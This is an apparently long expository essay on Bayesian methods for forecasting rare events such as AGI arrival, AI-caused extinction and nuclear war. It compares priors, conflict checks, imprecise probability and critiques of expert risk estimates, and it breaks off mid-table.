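How badly virtual counts fit the panel's forecasts depends on α, the number of virtual successes. With α = 1, the analyst needs 18.5 virtual years to match the panel's 80% chance of AGI by 2100, but the curve then gives a 41% chance by 2039, twice the panel's figure. Those 18.5 years are also far fewer than the 70 that have passed since 1956. If he keeps α = 1 and counts each of those 70 years as a failed trial, the chance of AGI by 2100 can't exceed 51%, whatever first-trial probability he chooses.

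A very large α fits much better. A known hazard of 2.2% a year also gives 80% by 2100, and it stays within about five percentage points of the panel's medians. But it would mean that the experts know the yearly chance of AGI almost exactly and would learn nothing about it from decades without AGI. That is a poor description of what they believe, because forecasters disagree so widely on this question.

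### Curves with a rising hazard

The simplest repair is a different curve for the waiting time. In a Weibull distribution, the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years, if it is going to arrive at all, is

e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and rises if k is greater than 1. With k = 1.43, s = 31 years and a 20% share for "never", the curve matches the panel's first three dates and comes close to the last:

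| Source of the forecast | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP medians | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| One virtual event in 18.5 virtual years | 41% | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| Known hazard of 2.2% a year | 25% | 41% | 57% | 80% |
| Weibull curve with 20% for "never" | 20% | 40% | 60% | 78% |

The overall hazard can fall again late in the century, even though k is greater than 1, because of the share assigned to "never". As the years pass without AGI, the probability that it is impossible rises.

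On this curve, the forecast can rise as time passes without AGI. In 2026, the chance of AGI within 11 years is 16%. If AGI has not arrived by 2039, the chance for the following 11 years is 25%, even though the probability that it never arrives has also risen, from 20% to 25%. A forecaster using virtual counts would have lowered her estimate.

She may not want to treat s as known. If she fixes k, she can use the gamma prior again by measuring time as t^k, because the hazard is constant on that scale. The chance of no AGI after t years, leaving aside the share for "never", becomes (β/(β + t^k))^α, and α is again a number of virtual events. She now has to choose k and the date at which t starts, and she can learn very little about either from a record without events.

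### Trials that speed up

Counting research effort or computing power also changes the scale on which time is measured. Whether this produces a rising hazard depends on how the forecaster defines a trial. Davidson defines a trial as a percentage increase, so when effort grows at a steady percentage rate, every year contains the same number of trials. The yearly hazard then falls, as it does when each calendar year is a trial. It can rise only while growth is accelerating.

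He assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and about 4% a year afterwards, and that spending on computing power for AI would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stay constant. In his projections, trials therefore come fastest before 2036, whereas the LEAP curve has its highest hazard between 2050 and 2065.

Counting absolute amounts of effort gives a different result. Suppose the prior is α virtual events in β virtual researcher-years, and researchers have so far put in R real ones. If R grows at a rate of g a year, the yearly hazard is

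α × g × R / (β + R)

This hazard rises as R grows and levels off at α × g. With one virtual event, growth of 11% a year and β equal to ten times the effort so far, the hazard would be 0.9% now, 2.3% in ten years and 4.7% in 20. The forecaster has to specify β, however. With one virtual event, β is the total effort at which she would originally have given AGI even odds, and if she sets it at 100 times the effort so far, today's hazard drops to 0.1%. Davidson preferred percentages because he was deeply uncertain about even the order of magnitude of the effort required.

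### Modelling the process

A forecaster willing to make more assumptions can model how AI research produces AGI. The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates trends in computing power and in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, estimates when AI could take over the coding in AI research, and simulates how much that would speed up the research. The hazard in such a model can take any shape. For example, it may stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly as systems approach the ability the modellers think AGI requires.

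The result depends on whether those assumptions are right, and people who build such models don't fully trust their own models. In April 2025, two variants of the group's earlier model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for AI that codes better than the best humans. One of the forecasters kept his own median at 2030, partly because the model might be flawed or leave out something important. By July, he had moved his date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

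Davidson's system of weights can include a model of this kind alongside the counting versions. But the weights will barely change if they are updated only when another year passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the LEAP hazard of 1.7% a year and the 0.27% from the 1/300 version. One more year without AGI would change the weights to 49.6% and 50.4%. A process model also predicts things that forecasters can observe much sooner, such as the length of task that AI will complete next year, and checking those predictions can change the model's weight far more. The counting versions make no such predictions, so a forecaster who wants to compare them with the process model on this evidence must first decide what each counting version would have led her to expect.

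## Checking the prior against the record and reporting the range

A counting prior implies how long the event would probably take, and the record can test that. A prior predictive check calculates how probable the record was under the prior as it stood before the record began. If the record was very improbable, the two are in prior-data conflict. The statistician George Box proposed such checks for whole models in 1980. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) explains how Evans and Moshonov later adapted his method to test the prior alone.

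Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and assumed a constant hazard. If 2026 ends without AGI, the record will contain 70 years without it. With α = 1, her forecast implies 20 virtual years, so she gave that record a chance of 20/90, or 22%. Other prior weights give other answers:

| Virtual events (α) | Virtual years (β) | Chance of 70 years without AGI | Chance of AGI in the 20 years after that |
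|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 22% | 18% |
| 10 | 279 | 11% | 43% |
| Rate known exactly | | 9% | 50% |

None of these chances is below 5%, the usual threshold for declaring a conflict, so all four priors pass, even though they disagree by a factor of 20 about the next two decades. *bayprior* also reports each result in bits, the number of heads in a row that would be equally surprising. The four forecasters range from 1.2 to 3.5 bits. The package's documentation recommends reading this as a matter of degree, because such checks typically lack the statistical power for a yes-or-no verdict. We can't increase the power here because there is only one history of AI research to check against.

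A prior that fits the record better is not necessarily a better prior. The prior with α = 0.1 fits the record best, but it gave AGI a 33% chance of arriving in 1957. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict with the data and still bias the analysis.

The check also depends on the model. If the forecaster had expected the hazard to rise in proportion to time, and had been sure of the curve, she would have given 70 years without AGI a 0.02% chance. Her forecast would clearly have failed the check, but the failure wouldn't show whether her 50% or the curve was wrong. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025) treat these as separate faults in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, since a prior can conflict with the data even when the rest of the model is right.

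The check is very weak for nuclear war. Evans and Moshonov's version adds up the probabilities, under the prior, of all records that were no more probable than the actual one. For any gamma prior with α of 1 or less, the most probable number of wars is zero, which is also the actual number, so the total is 100% whatever rate the prior implies. (*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) finds the same for a uniform prior over proportions.) An analyst can instead calculate the probability of no wars under the prior. With α = 1, a prior from 1949 would put this below 5% only if it had given nuclear war a chance of about 20% or more in the first year. A prior elicited in 2026 can't be tested this way, because the expert already knew the record.

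### How conflict gets averaged away

Standard updating can hide a conflict between the prior and the record. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, trace the problem to conjugate priors, whose posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data. If the two are far apart, the posterior mean falls between them, and the posterior's spread doesn't reflect the disagreement.

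*Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* gives an example. An expert expects a component to last nine weeks on average, and her opinion counts as two observations. Two components then fail after one week and two weeks. The expected lifetime falls to 6.4 weeks, and the standard deviation of the model's lifetime parameter falls from 103 to 30. (The paper reports 146 and 61, but its own distribution gives the lower figures.) An expert who had expected seven weeks, and then saw failures at six and seven, would have almost the same posterior, so the first expert ends up about as confident as the second even though the data badly contradicted her estimate.

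The gamma model has the same weakness. After k events, its relative uncertainty falls from 1/√α to 1/√(α + k), whether or not anyone expected them. A surprising run of events can increase the standard deviation, because it raises the whole estimate, but the relative uncertainty still falls. If there are no events, the relative uncertainty stays the same. The 1956 forecaster with α = 10 started with a rate of 3.6% a year, give or take 1.1 points. After seventy years without an event, which she had considered unlikely, her estimate is 2.9%, give or take 0.9 points.

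*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) notes that a conflict between the prior and the data sometimes needs no response because the data outweigh the prior. Years without the event are never enough on their own to outweigh it.

### Mixing in a vague prior

One remedy is to allow in advance for the expert being wrong by combining the expert's prior with a vague one and giving each a weight. According to the FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), such a weight can be read as the probability that the source applies. The guidance discusses these weights for trials that borrow data from earlier ones, but the arithmetic is the same for an expert's prior.

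Take the forecaster with α = 10 and give her prior a weight of 80%. The other 20% goes to a vague prior of half a virtual event in 10 virtual years. The analyst then updates the mixture in three steps:

1. He adds the 70 quiet years to each prior's β. Hers now gives AGI a 43% chance in the next 20 years, and the vague prior gives it 11%.
2. He multiplies each weight by the chance that its prior gave to the record, which was 11% for hers and 35% for the vague one. This gives 0.085 and 0.071.
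3. He rescales these to add up to 1. Her weight has fallen from 80% to 55%, and the combined forecast is 28%.

The yearly rate now has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, up from 0.9 under her prior alone. Davidson's weights on rival versions of his model change by the same rule.

The result depends heavily on how vague the vague prior is. Suppose the analyst had used 1 virtual event in a hundredth of a virtual year, which spreads the probability over rates up to hundreds of events a year. This prior gives 70 quiet years a chance of about 1 in 7,000, so the expert's weight would rise to 99.97% even though the record had surprised her. This is a form of Lindley's paradox. The more widely a prior spreads its probability, the less it gives to any particular record, and the more weight a mistaken rival prior receives. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification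 component* (2025) concludes that analysts can use very vague components safely if they choose the weight and the spread together. Mikkola and colleagues advise against practically flat priors in any case.

An analyst could also use the data to set the weight. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a method that adds just enough of the vague prior to remove the conflict. With a 5% threshold, it would add none here, because the forecaster gave the record an 11% chance. The method also uses the record twice, once to pick the prior and once to update it. Choosing the components and weights before looking at the data avoids this, and the FDA asks drug companies to do so. It is too late to do this for AGI and nuclear war, because anyone who might choose the weights already knows the record.

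### Walter and Coolen's sets of priors

The second remedy avoids choosing weights. The expert gives a range for the prior mean and another for the pseudocount, the number of virtual trials. Every combination within those ranges is a prior, and the analyst updates them all. For a yearly chance with a prior mean of y and a pseudocount of m, s events in n years give a posterior mean of

(m × y + s) / (m + n)

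He reports the lowest and highest values that this takes over the set.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at 0.5% to 2% a year, and says her knowledge is worth between 50 and 200 years of observation. The table shows the updated range after four possible records of the next 50 years. The middle column fixes the pseudocount at 100 for comparison.

| Years with an explosion, out of 50 | Pseudocount fixed at 100 | Pseudocount from 50 to 200 |
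|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3%–1.3% | 0.25%–1.6% |
| 1 | 1.0%–2.0% | 0.8%–2.0% |
| 3 | 2.3%–3.3% | 1.6%–4.0% |
| 5 | 3.7%–4.7% | 2.4%–6.0% |

With a fixed pseudocount, the range is always one percentage point wide, however surprising the record. When the pseudocount varies too, the range is narrowest after one explosion, which matches the expert's forecast, and three times as wide after five. It widens because the priors give the data different weights. After five explosions, the priors with 50 virtual years move halfway to the observed frequency of 10%, while those with 200 move only a fifth of the way. Walter and Coolen have designed a more complicated set of priors whose range narrows further when data and prior agree especially well.

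Records without events are an awkward case. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) defines a conflict as an observed frequency outside the expert's range. By that definition, 50 years without an explosion conflict with a forecast of 0.5% to 2% a year, although an expert who believed 1% would have given such a record a 61% chance. Updating on the record narrows the range slightly in percentage points, from 1.5 to 1.35, but raises the ratio of its top to its bottom from 4 to 6.4. This ratio would approach 16 if the quiet continued, because the priors in the set contain anything from a quarter of a virtual event to four, and quiet years add no events to any of them.

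### What a report should show

Readers can judge a combined estimate only if they can see what it is based on. The FDA asks companies to report the sources they used for the prior, any sources they left out and why, a measure of the prior's influence, and the results under other reasonable priors. Forecasters can report much the same information with their estimates.

Suppose three experts in 2026 give nuclear war a 10%, 30% and 50% chance within 100 years, and a government wants a figure for the next ten. The analyst converts each answer with α = 1 and averages the results:

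| Version of the estimate | Chance of nuclear war within ten years |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.8% |
| Without the experts: 77 quiet years plus 0.5, 1 or 2 virtual events | 5.9%, 11% or 22% |
| With α = 0.1 or α = 10 | 18% or 3.8% |
| Each expert alone | 1.1%, 4.1% and 9.1% |
| With a logarithmic pool | 3.5% |

Even without the experts, the answer depends partly on judgment, because the analyst still has to choose the number of virtual events. The FDA likewise notes that statisticians have no single preferred choice among priors meant to add no information, and that these priors can have a large effect when data are scarce.

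Averaging the experts' results hides an eightfold difference between them. *bayprior* measures how far two experts' distributions overlap, and its documentation suggests reporting them separately when the overlap is small. It also draws a tornado plot, a bar chart of how far the answer moves as each input varies, with the longest bar at the top. In this example the top bar would be α, which the experts never mentioned and the analyst set by convention. Asking the experts a second question, about how firmly they hold their views, would therefore help the government more than debating how to average those views.

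The length of a bar also depends on how far the analyst varies the input. If he had tried only α = 0.5 and α = 2, that bar would have been much shorter, so he needs to give the range he used and his reason for it.

### Imprecise probability

The estimates in the table run from 1.1% to 22%, and the analyst must decide whether to report one of them, using the others as checks, or to report the whole range. In the first approach, often called robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst tries a set of priors and keeps a single answer if the choice of prior doesn't matter. The second approach follows the theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley set out in 1991. An event has a lower and an upper probability, and the gap between them shows how precise an estimate the evidence supports.

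Wang and colleagues build such ranges by drawing a lower and an upper curve and including every prior whose shape fits between them. In the simplest case, the upper curve is four times the lower one everywhere. Where a single prior might give a 30% probability that the yearly rate is above 1%, the range then runs from 10% to 63%. Data move both ends of this range, but the odds at the top stay 16 times the odds at the bottom. If the two curves have different shapes, the gap can grow or shrink with the data, and they treat unusual growth as a sign of conflict between the prior and the data.

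The common objection is that such ranges may not settle a decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of nuclear war within ten years is above 5%. For values of α between 0.1 and 10, the experts' average ranges from 3.8% to 18%, so the precaution is worth taking under only some of the priors. The government then needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case or limiting regret, and choosing that rule may be as arbitrary as choosing α.

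The objection applies most strongly to someone who claims to know very little. Walter and Coolen describe a model that allows any prior mean between 0 and 1 and fixes only the pseudocount. With a pseudocount of 1 and 77 years without nuclear war, the chance of one in the coming year is between 0 and 1.3%. The lower end will stay at zero until there is a war, so the model can never be used to show that any precaution is worth paying for.

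Many decisions, however, are the same across the whole range. A precaution that is worthwhile at any chance above 1% is justified under every α from 0.1 to 10, and one that requires 30% is justified under none. For the precaution that requires 5%, reporting only the main estimate of 4.8% would have ruled it out because of the analyst's choice of α. A government that sees the range knows that the decision is still open.

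### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that the problem starts with what experts are asked. He proposes that policymakers ask them for the probability of an AI catastrophe and also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

He explains the difference with a die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two are known to be blank, so at most four could have a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The probability, estimated from the three sides seen, is 1/3. These terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence in which Belief in an event and Belief in its opposite need not add up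 to 1.

Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is C/(C + N). In a study he cites, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Nobody asked either group for the three numbers, so the worried group's 25% could mean 0.25, 0.75 and no ignorance, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is almost total ignorance. The two groups could even have the same C, 0.0005, and disagree only about the case against catastrophe.

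This improves on a bare percentage and requires only two questions. But the probability derived from a triplet with so much ignorance is fragile. If the expert raised her 0.001 to 0.003, her probability would double from 25% to 50%. If she instead divided her ignorance equally between the two outcomes, she would get about 50% without changing the triplet.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If each assigns the rest of their confidence to there being no catastrophe, the combinations in which they conflict carry 29% of the probability. Dempster's rule discards those combinations and rescales the others, which gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts them as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If each expert instead assigns the rest of their confidence to ignorance,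 Belief rises to 32% and Plausibility to 100%. All these results treat the experts as independent. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling.

Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with varied and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. He cites Lotfi Zadeh, who gave the best-known paradox. Of two doctors, one is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and the other is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives the tumour 100%, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

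Using Belief and Plausibility instead of probability would also mean giving up several tools. Forecasters have decades of practice with probabilities and established ways to score them, and Lohn concedes that the new numbers may be less accurate because forecasters lack such practice with them. An official can multiply a probability by a loss to decide what a precaution is worth, but a Belief of 0.001 with a Plausibility of 0.997 gives her no single figure to multiply. A gamma prior also specifies how far another quiet year should lower the forecast. With a triplet, someone must first decide how much evidence against catastrophe a quiet year provides.

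Lohn looks beyond probability more to clarify how people think and communicate about risk than to improve accuracy. He also expects that high Plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policy. Policymakers would have to read those figures with care, because Plausibility is high for anything that nobody has evidence against. He considers probability distributions better than single numbers but objects that they impose a structure the evidence rarely justifies. A set of priors relaxes some of that structure. It can distinguish an expert who knows little from one who is confident that the risk is low, and the analyst can still update it every year.

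## Whether pooling is defensible without a clear reference class or mechanism

An analyst can report every reasonable prior and still face a more basic objection, that nobody had good grounds for any of the numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this objection to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept such forecasts as academic work or as a help with private decisions, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones. They oppose basing public policy on a probability of extinction. Their argument has six steps:

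1. A government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it acts on a probability, it must be able to explain where the number came from.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory of the process, or from her own judgement.
3. No past cases resemble extinction by AI closely enough.
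4. No theory describes the process well enough to calculate a chance.
5. Judgement without cases or a theory is guesswork, and no track record can show whose guesses deserve trust.
6. Averaging many guesses doesn't help if the forecasters share the same biases.

They are judging the evidence so far and do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. Nuclear war also lacks close precedents and a tested theory, so much of the argument applies to it too.

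### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and focus on how much the choice matters. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% with the set of drivers used for comparison, which is good enough for setting premiums. Tetlock argues that even Greece's possible exit from the eurozone belonged to several usable classes, such as failed negotiations and countries leaving international agreements. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

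Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, worked out what a forecaster would get from such classes. He collected dozens of measurements and converted them into priors for the effects of superhuman AGI. These are his figures for extinction over 50 years:

| Cases taken to resemble superhuman AGI | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Animals that met a newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
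| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, bioterrorism and other alleged threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's overall priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimates how much of humanity's present resources AGI would control, with results from 5% to 60%. Newly capable species have taken about 6% on average, governments and companies hold about 20%, and his projections of existing automation cover 34% to 69% of the economy. Some of these figures are shares and others are probabilities, so 20% could mean that humanity loses a fifth of its resources or that it has a one in five chance of losing control of everything. He calls the work rough, and his average for automation is lower than the lowest estimate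 it summarises.

Estimates can vary almost as widely within one reference class. After humans spread across the world, 67% of the genera of large animals died out. Freitas-Groff divides this by four, the number of great-ape genera, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the other three, and gets 17%. Dividing by the 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%. Both calculations use the same fossils and differ only in how many genera count as relatively intelligent.

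The estimates from inventions depend on a count in the same way. His prior for them is a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, which is equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half an escape. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). His highest estimate corresponds to an n of about 7, and his lowest to an n of about 80. Since no invention has caused human extinction, the numerator is always the 0.5 from his prior.

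Averaging the classes doesn't give a clear answer either, because the result depends on the type of mean. His weighted arithmetic mean for the probability of extinction over 50 years is 3.8%, and his weighted geometric mean is 0.03%, less than a hundredth as much.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can always respond with another class. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low figure. For instance, anyone with a high estimate probably gives a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals. This is a good reason to publish the table, but it doesn't justify using the average as a forecast.

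### A judgement that needs no population

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to constrain how people reason and decide, not just those that define probability as a frequency. He separates two versions of it. The metaphysical version concerns which class determines an event's true probability, and he thinks it disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional on something. Extinction by AI can have one probability given that AGI is a new species and another given that it is a threatening invention, without contradiction. The epistemological version concerns which of those probabilities someone should act on, and he concedes that it remains.

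Followers of de Finetti argue that a forecaster doesn't need a population of similar past events, because exchangeability is her own judgement and she can apply it to trials that have never taken place. If she says that one virtual catastrophe in ten virtual arrivals of AGI describes her belief, and she updates consistently, she makes no logical error.

Someone who gives a probability of one in a million can use the same defence. Each forecaster's judgement binds only those who share it, so a sceptic has no reason to change his mind.

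In most of statistics this matters less, because people's estimates converge as they observe more data. Suppose two forecasters each start with 100 virtual years, one with a single virtual event and the other with ten. If they then observe 200 events in 10,000 years, their estimates become 1.99% and 2.08% a year. If they observe no events, the second estimate stays ten times the first, however many years pass. De Finetti's theory therefore permits a forecast of an unprecedented event, but it doesn't lead people with different priors to agree on one.

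### A theory of the process

A forecaster doesn't need close precedents if she understands what produces the event. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that could end civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and can estimate the energy needed to fill the sky with dust and ruin world agriculture.

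Data on small events are much less helpful when people cause them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously. The pattern held over three orders of magnitude of deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the line describing the pattern curved slightly downward, the result could be a thousand times smaller, and the line's slope changed considerably during the 50 years.

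AI forecasters have less to extrapolate from than asteroid forecasters do. Several have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far weaker than the ones behind asteroid forecasts, and point out that the AI assumptions don't address loss of control.

Forecasters often divide an unprecedented event into steps, some of which have precedents. In March 2022, Samotsvety did this for the risk that a Londoner would die in a nuclear attack. In a critique, Scoblic and Rosenberg argued that a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO is a poor place to start because it has no historical analogue. They argued that conventional fighting would almost certainly come first, and that the two sides' long history of approaching and avoiding it gives at least a rough comparison. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in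 nuclear policy, estimated a 5% chance of conventional war within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| London is hit, if there is an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Well-informed residents can't escape first | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of people killed, if London is hit | 78% | 78% | 1 |
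| Chance of death within a year | 0.03% | 0.44% | 16 |

Scoblic's 65% for the second step began as even odds, which he thought reasonable because strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone can control escalation, and they have little data. But even odds are neutral only if the possible outcomes are "contained" and "not contained". Scoblic points out that a forecaster could instead list six outcomes: an isolated accident, a nuclear war limited to one battlefield, one region of Ukraine, all of Ukraine, or Ukraine and its neighbours, and a wider war. Equal weights on these give the wider war a 17% chance, almost the same as Samotsvety's figure for London. A forecaster who is ignorant of the odds has no basis for choosing one list over the other, just as the seismologists had no basis for deciding whether a decade was one trial or ten.

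Pooling adds a further problem, because the steps depend on one another. Suppose half of a panel thinks leaders can control escalation, and gives a 10% chance that London is hit and a 10% chance that residents can't escape. The other half thinks leaders can't control it, and gives 90% for each. The panel's average probability that both happen is 41%, found by multiplying each expert's two estimates and then averaging the results. Averaging the estimates for each step first and then multiplying gives only 25%. titotal describes a similar mistake by the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming even odds at each of six stages. Silver probably didn't account for how a candidate strong enough to survive one stage was more likely to survive the next.

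Estimates can differ widely even when they are based on the same model. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both were calculated by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

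### When quiet years are not trials

A forecaster who can't model the whole process may still know whether the event could have happened in a given year, and virtual counts depend on this. Nuclear war could have started in any year since 1949. Extinction by superhuman AGI can't happen until someone builds one, so the years before that are not trials of it. Researchers sometimes call a steady risk like nuclear war a state risk, and a risk tied to a particular event, like building AGI, a step risk.

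Freitas-Groff keeps yearly risks separate from risks per event for this reason. An asteroid strike, for example, has a yearly chance of occurring and a chance of killing everyone if it does. He admits that choosing between them is sometimes a matter of judgement.

The distinction changes the result a great deal. An expert who gives the first superhuman AGI a 10% chance of causing extinction could express this as one virtual extinction in ten virtual arrivals. There have been no real arrivals, so her figure stays at 10% however many years pass without one. If an analyst counts the 70 years since 1956 as 70 trials without a catastrophe, her figure falls to 1 in 80, or 1.25%. That reduction is an error because the 70 years are evidence about how hard AGI is to build, as in Davidson's model, but not about what happens after it is built.

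They do affect the timing. The chance of extinction by a given date is the chance that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it proves fatal. With the LEAP panel's medians as a stand-in for the arrival of superhuman AGI, the expert's 10% gives a 2% chance of extinction by 2039 and 8% by 2100. If 2039 passes without AGI, the figure for 2100 falls to 7.5%, entirely because an arrival before 2100 has become less likely. (This treats a catastrophe as immediate.)

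Once AGI exists, some of the danger may become steady from year to year, as nuclear danger did once both sides had the bomb. The analyst would then need a separate prior for the yearly risk and would start counting years without a catastrophe when AGI arrives.

Years of safe use of today's AI systems would be evidence about future systems only if the causes of a catastrophe were already present in weaker ones. titotal expects that treating today's many systems as trials, none of which has killed everyone, would give a very low risk, but the result would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about. Freitas-Groff made such a calculation and labels it a tenuous, poor fit.

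Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence if nobody would survive the disaster, because anyone looking back over the record must live in a world where it hasn't happened, however likely it was. Beard and colleagues describe this effect and note that most estimates ignore it. On this view, an analyst can add 77 years to β for a nuclear war that most people would survive, but not for one that would kill everyone.

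### Judgement and track records

A forecaster without close cases or a tested theory can still claim that her judgement deserves trust because it has been good before. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. The two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' published reasons and found only speculation that anyone might offer, with no special knowledge or quantitative models.

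Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters' scores can't be used to identify who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too unless it is below 1%, when she reports 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

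Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A tournament could ask 1,000 questions about rare events with short deadlines. The scores would show who exaggerates ordinary rare risks, but the analyst would still have to assume that the same people exaggerate the risk from AI.

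Scoring rules could also affect what forecasters report. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, and no later forecast can make up for it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the top of her range, though they add in a note that the rule actually rewards reporting the mean. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right does best by reporting about 0.5%. That is about 50 times the lower figure, but it is also the right number for calculating an expected loss.

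titotal has other explanations for why estimates vary so much. A guess about Tanzania's population can be wrong by only so much, because everyone knows it is more than ten people and fewer than a billion. The probability of extinction has no such natural limits. People may also confuse ignorance with moderation. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might say 5% for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because ruling it out would seem arrogant, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. And once a respected thinker has said 5%, others may adopt that figure and create a false consensus. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

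Narayanan and Kapoor think the errors mostly push estimates of AI risk upwards, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it or join forecasting communities. titotal's list includes biases in both directions. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, for example, and may avoid frightening information. These biases are good reasons to give a wide range, but they don't show which end is closer to the truth.

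Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone makes claims about the future, and that refusing to use numbers only makes the claims vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a forecast without a number. Defenders also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still saying that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Pooled judgement succeeded in this case, but the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border, and invasions have many precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for such events.

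The fifth step of their argument therefore holds for extinction by AI on present evidence. Nobody has shown that skill with testable questions carries over to forecasting extinction, and the 2022 tournament found no clear link between accuracy and views on catastrophe. This is a different reason from the one they stress, because small risks can be tested.

### Better methods and what they cost

If judgement is unavoidable, analysts can at least collect it carefully. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential risks. In 45% of them, the number rested at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. This included every source on AI. They rated ten methods, including these six:

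| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending data with a simple model | Low | Low | High | Low |
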